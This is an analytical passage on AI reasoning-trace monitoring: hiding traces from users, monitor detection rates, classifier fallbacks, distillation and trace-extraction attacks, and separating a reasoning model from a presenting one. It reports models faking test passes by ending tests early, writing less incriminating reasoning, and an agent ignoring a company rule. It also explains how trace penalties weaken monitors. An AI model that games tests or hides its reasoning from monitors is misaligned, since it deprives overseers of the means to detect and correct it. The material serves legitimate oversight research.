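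The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This corroboration is useful because the institute doesn't train the models and has no design choices to defend.

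### What a developer gets for leaving traces alone

The argument for not scoring traces has always been that it preserves something valuable while giving up only modest gains, such as the small improvement in honest work in OpenAI's coding experiment or the better recognition of risks with SAVeR². Recent results do not make those forgone gains any smaller, but the value of what the developer preserves does seem to be changing.

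Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of misconduct that requires written reasoning, whether or not training penalised the trace. When misconduct doesn't require written reasoning, the monitor relies on the model's habit of writing things down. It catches 60% of these cases if the trace was left alone and 10% if training penalised it. In the last row, the habit has weakened without any penalty on the trace, and the monitor catches only 25% of these cases.

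| Model | Misconduct that requires writing | Caught, trace left alone | Caught, trace penalised | Gain from leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 70% | 81% | 66% | 15 points |
| Later model, same habit | 30% | 69% | 34% | 35 points |
| Later model, weaker habit | 30% | 44.5% | 34% | 10.5 points |

In the middle row, the model has less need to write out its reasoning. This makes monitoring worse overall, but it surprisingly makes the rule against penalising traces more important, because the monitor depends more on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down anyway, which a penalty would destroy. Better reasoning without a trace therefore weakens the case for leaving traces alone only if that habit also fades.

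The results for Astra suggest that reasoning traces are becoming less useful for oversight. OpenAI reports that the model puts less incriminating information in its trace, and says that it has tried to keep supervision away from the reasoning process throughout. Spillover from training on outputs, habits learned from earlier models' text and shorter reasoning could all contribute. If this continues, developers will move towards the last row of the table, where they still accept all the drawbacks of not scoring traces but get less oversight in return.

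A lower return is a reason to spend more on protections that don't depend on the trace. It doesn't justify penalising traces, since the penalty makes detection worse even in the last row. Pachocki hopes to combine trace monitoring with monitors that read the model's activations, and wants to find training methods that make traces more monitorable. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. If a developer delayed a more capable model until it could monitor it, the delay would be part of the monitorability tax, but the benchmark comparisons in this field don't count it.

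## Filtering only what users see

A developer can also leave the model's reasoning trace without a safety constraint and control who reads it. The developer's monitor reads the full trace, and users get an edited version or none. This avoids the safety tax of retraining the model and puts no new pressure on it to conceal its reasoning, but users have to rely on the developer to read the trace for them.

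### How the arrangement works

A request typically goes through four steps:

1. The model writes its full trace and an answer.
2. The developer's monitor reads the trace, the answer and any actions the model took, either before the user sees the answer or afterwards.
3. If the monitor objects, the developer can block the answer, send the request to another model or investigate the account.
4. Otherwise, the user gets the answer with a summary of the trace, a redacted trace or no trace.

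In the earlier example, the user who wants to get mace past airport security would see only the refusal and perhaps a line about airport rules. The developer would keep the passage on concealing the spray. Step-by-step moderation such as SFCoT would rewrite that passage while the model was still reasoning, whereas this filter edits a copy after the model has finished.

The monitor works much better when it can read the full text. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases where the model ended tests early to fake a pass. A monitor that also read the trace caught 95%.

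Even when its trace is hidden from users, the model may still know that someone is reading it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that telling models about a monitor slightly but noticeably increased their control over their traces.

### From o1 to the present policy

OpenAI adopted this arrangement with its first reasoning model, o1. In the September 2024 announcement, it argued that a hidden trace could let developers check a model for signs of manipulation, but only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the trace to comply with its policies or please users. It hid the trace because it didn't want users to see the unaligned text it might contain, and also for reasons of user experience and competitive advantage. Users instead saw a model-written summary of the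 trace, and OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, the two-stage method it had used to teach its o-series models safety rules. In the first stage, a model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policies, then writes a reasoning trace that applies the policies, followed by an answer. A judge model, given the same policies, selects the best examples. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on these examples without the policy text, so it has to learn the rules and recall them in its reasoning.

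The second stage is reinforcement learning. A judge again scores the model against the policies, but it sees only the prompt and the answer. OpenAI hid the trace from the judge to avoid rewarding deceptive reasoning. The paper reported better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

The first stage of deliberative alignment partly constrains the trace, because it teaches the model what a safe trace looks like. A model could learn to cite the policies without relying on them. This stage probably reduces capability only slightly if the examples are good. Training on the similarly built STAR-1 dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 points.

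In March 2026, OpenAI described its policy as an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. Read literally, this would also rule out fine-tuning on example traces, though the company seems to mean mainly rewards. Two months later, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded GPT-5.4's traces. Even full compliance with the policy wouldn't prevent feedback spillover, in which training on a model's outputs also changes its traces.

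### What the companies show today

OpenAI doesn't give developers who build on its models the raw trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide, they can request a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. They can't read the encrypted copy, but they can send it back with later messages for the model to use. OpenAI still showed users only summaries when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

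Summaries haven't always been available. *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* is a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the time of GPT-5. A reply there about the company's internal progress confirmed that o3 sometimes omitted the summary, particularly when a request included tools. A record matters most for these requests because the model can act on other systems. Developers also had to verify their organisation to get summaries at all.

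Anthropic has a similar system. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the model's reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool and found a 600-character signature but no text. According to his reading of the documentation, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, Anthropic holds the key, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text. The thinking that users can display in the tool is a summary. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, *Preserved thinking*, adds rules on which models can read a returned trace and when.

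Google introduced "thought summaries" for its Gemini models in May 2025. Its documentation says developers can request these summaries of the model's raw thoughts along with the answer. All three companies offer a summary as the standard view, and none routinely shows the text that its own monitors can read.

### What the filter costs in capability

Editing the displayed reasoning after the model has finished can't change how it solved the problem, so benchmark accuracy stays the same if no answers are blocked. Capability can fall only when the developer acts on what a monitor or classifier finds, or when measures that keep the reasoning secret interfere with later work.

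Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's capabilities, or frontier AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) reported that Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and similar to those of the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they did.

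In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a triggered classifier sends the request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user which model answered. Developers who use the programming interface don't get this fallback by default. Suppose the classifiers wrongly trigger on a share $q$ of harmless requests, and that the new and old models have accuracies $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ on them. The average loss is then

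$$q\,(A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}) \text{ with a fallback, and } q\,A_{\text{new}} \text{ with a refusal.}$$

Suppose the main model is 80% accurate, the fallback is 70% accurate, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of requests. Using the fallback for those requests lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while refusing them lowers it by 1.6. A fallback therefore loses little accuracy when the filter makes only occasional mistakes.

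For security work, $q$ is close to 1 by design. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8. A professional defending a company's software would lose most of what the new model adds, unless Anthropic accepts the company as a trusted partner. An average score across mathematics and general coding would hardly show this loss.

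Without a fallback like the stronger model's, the drop can be almost total. On a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% without Anthropic's "Tier 3" safeguards and 1.0% with them. For Opus 4.7, the scores were 73.1% and 7.1%. A blocking system can therefore remove nearly all of a capability without changing the model's weights or reasoning. These scores don't measure wrongful blocking, since the safeguards are meant to reduce them.

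None of these figures isolates the effect of hiding a trace, because the classifiers respond to the subject of a request and Anthropic could also run them on a model with a public trace. But the comparison is the best available guide to what happens when a developer controls access and leaves the reasoning alone. It suggests little or no capability loss on ordinary tasks and a large loss in a few restricted fields.

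An early version of one safeguard was more harmful to honest users. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that Fable 5 silently gave worse answers when a request looked like an attempt to copy its capabilities. Critics pointed out that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. The system card's changelog of 11 June records a similar change to a different safeguard, the one on frontier AI development. For anyone measuring capability, a silent reduction in quality is worse than a refusal because the test results don't show that a safeguard caused the wrong answers.

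### Costs in long conversations

Keeping a trace secret can also reduce capability in tasks that take many turns. An application that continues a conversation has to send the trace back in sealed form, or the model loses its earlier reasoning. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts a returned trace only if nothing before it in the conversation has changed. Otherwise, the system rejects the request or drops the affected reasoning. This check is on by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

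Many ordinary programs edit the earlier conversation by updating the date in the instructions, shortening old tool results to save space, or adding a tool halfway through. OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. When the model loses its earlier reasoning, it has to think again, which takes more tokens and time and can make the answer worse, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's measures. Both companies advise developers to add to a conversation without changing what came before.

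A fallback also leaves the model without earlier reasoning. Opus models can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so if a classifier triggers on the fiftieth turn of a debugging session, the older Opus model takes over with the messages but not the reasoning behind them. If Fable 5.1 resumes on the next turn, it can read its earlier reasoning again, provided the application kept it. A false alarm in a long task could therefore reduce performance by more than the difference between the two models on a benchmark of single questions.

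False alarms also accumulate over many requests, just as they do over the steps of a long trace. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its new defences wrongly blocked less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the user gets no response. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November report gives no comparable error rate.

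Hidden reasoning also makes the wait feel longer, because the user may see nothing until the model starts its answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* suggests asking for a short visible preamble before the deeper reasoning. If a monitor has to approve the answer before the user sees it, the wait gets longer still. Monitoring afterwards avoids this delay but can't stop a harmful action the model has already taken.

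### What a student model learns from an exposed trace

Companies also hide traces to prevent distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's abilities by training on its outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls this a common and efficient technique when the teacher's owner permits it. The safety concern is that the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that developers have released distilled models without proportionally strong protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

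OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) tested how much the exact trace contributes. A teacher model of roughly Astra's ability worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both copies also received a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

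日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The token budgets are weighted counts of the student's output.

| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after, largest budget (about 520,000 tokens) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
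| ExploitBench, after, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With enough room to reason, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests, with final differences of 9.8 and 7.8 points. Exposed traces can therefore transfer capability that summaries don't, which supports the argument for hiding the traces.

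At the small budget, the student trained on summaries does better. It has learned to be brief, while a student trained on long traces may write long traces itself and run out of tokens. The full trace's advantage therefore depends on how much computation the student can use. The experiment also covers only one teacher and one student, and OpenAI says it is continuing to test other students and training procedures.

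Summaries don't stop distillation either. At the largest budget, the students trained on them reached 73% and 80% of the final scores of the student trained on full traces. We can't tell from those percentages how much the students learned from the summaries, because the reported figures don't include scores from before training. With the same reinforcement learning in both cases, a student that started at 20% on ExploitBench would have gained only 6.2 points when trained on summaries, compared with 16 when trained on full traces.

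Hiding reasoning traces is also useful only if people can't extract them. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to obtain the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For at least the first weeks after Astra's release in September, its traces were much less private than they appeared.

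### Users who can't check the work

O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them. In his experience of automated systems, the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in the trace, and a customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done damage. McCanna objects that a business that promises its clients an audit trail can log what an agent received, produced and did, but not the reasoning behind it.

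OpenAI's 60% and 95% detection rates suggest that this loss could be large. A customer who can't see the trace has the same information as the monitor that sees only actions. A summary should help, but it may leave out a brief remark about skipping a test, which can be the only evidence. Repeating the experiment with a third monitor that reads the actions and the summary would be useful, since that is what customers have.

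The usual reply is that the developer's monitor reads the full trace on the customer's behalf. This works for misconduct the developer looks for, such as hacking, but is less convincing for mistakes that matter only to the customer. For example, an agent that decides to ignore a company's refund rule doesn't violate OpenAI's or Anthropic's policies, so neither developer would have a reason to flag it.

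Users may also overestimate what the raw text would tell them. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning is denser, has more jargon and is harder to interpret than that of earlier models, so a good summary may be more useful to a non-specialist. Showing the raw text would also pressure developers to make it presentable, which hiding it is meant to avoid. This pressure isn't always bad. A preference for readable traces also led DeepSeek to reward its model for sticking to one language, and a hidden trace could become hard to read without any customer noticing.

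### Trusting the developer

If only the developer reads the trace, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of it. The public learned about the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies themselves, which is a reason for caution. Developers also have a commercial interest in secrecy. In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace, and its distillation experiment supports a policy that protects its business as well as the public.

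Giving independent reviewers access can replace some of this trust without making every trace public. The UK AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5's monitorability, and Anthropic's system card includes the institute's findings. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the accidental grading before publication. But a company can usually decide whom to invite and what to show them, so these reviews are weaker than a standing right to inspect.

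If McCanna is right about the signatures, customers' logs already contain the encrypted reasoning from each session. After an incident, Anthropic could decrypt the relevant part for an investigator, and the customer's copy would help show that the company had not selected or changed the text. Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face relied on traces, so access after an incident can be valuable even when routine access is too risky. Such access wouldn't give customers the early warning that O'Shei wants.

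### Hazardous text that still exists

A dangerous passage hidden from users stays in the developer's systems until the developer deletes it, and an employee or an intruder might find it there. The passage can also leak through another channel. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now checks both a model's answers and the values it passes to external tools, because reasoning can end up in either.

Access controls and short storage periods reduce this risk, though short storage also leaves less evidence for later investigations. The passage is usually less dangerous than the model that wrote it, since anyone who steals the model can produce more such text. For most harmful requests, hiding the passage from the user therefore removes most of the added danger, and the monitor can still use the remaining copy. The exception would be a trace containing something unusually hazardous and hard to reproduce,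 such as a working design for a new pathogen. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that never writes such a thing, even if that model is somewhat less capable or harder to monitor.

### Models that anyone can run

Filtering only works if a company controls the user's access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it themselves and read every token. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its trace, as a user notes in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. DeepSeek-R1 also gives full access.

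*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines this limit for twenty ways of governing AI while it is in use, including monitoring of traces. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but this assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can survive on a hosting platform. For example, a platform that hosts DeepSeek-R1 could hide the model's traces, but a user could avoid the platform by downloading the model.

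For open-weight models, the developer therefore has to either let users see hazardous reasoning or train the model not to write it, with the drawbacks measured in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments. Open weights also let customers run their own monitors on the full trace, and most of the experiments on concealed reasoning required models whose traces researchers could read and train.

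### One model to reason and another to present

A compromise is to separate the reasoning from the presentation completely. Companies already do this for summaries. According to Anthropic's documentation on extended thinking, a different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never sees it. Training the summariser to be tactful or to omit dangerous details therefore doesn't change the reasoning model. But the reasoning model still writes the answer, so rewarding it for good-looking answers can also affect its reasoning trace.

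Kokotajlo's "mind and face" proposal closes this gap by having the second model, the face, write the answer as well. The developer can then train the face to follow every policy on style and safety, and train the mind only on whether the task succeeded. In the spillover experiments, this separation wasn't reliable on its own. Adding reward targeting kept the traces mostly readable, but sharply lowered the training reward on one of the three tasks.

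Handing the trace to a second model could reduce accuracy if that model misunderstands it. In Anwar and colleagues' repair experiment, the original model solved about 98% as many coding problems from the repaired model's traces as the repaired model did. At that rate, if the model that reasons could solve 80% of problems alone, the combined system would solve 78.4%. But the two models in the experiment were the same size and closely related, and a small model writing the final answer might do much worse on a long program.

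The face could also mislead users by turning an uncertain trace into a confident answer. The developer has both texts, so it can test for this and reward the face for accurately reporting the uncertainty in the trace. That reward scores only the face's output, so it need not put training pressure on the trace.

The separation is hardest to maintain for agents. A model that writes a single answer at the end has an obvious point at which to switch from mind to face, but an agent sends emails, edits files and calls other programs while it reasons. OpenAI notes that its newer models can produce visible text between stretches of thinking and think between tool calls. If the face writes every email and command, it has to read the new reasoning each time, which adds delay and another chance for error. If the mind writes them, the developer has to supervise the mind's output again, and spillover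 becomes possible.
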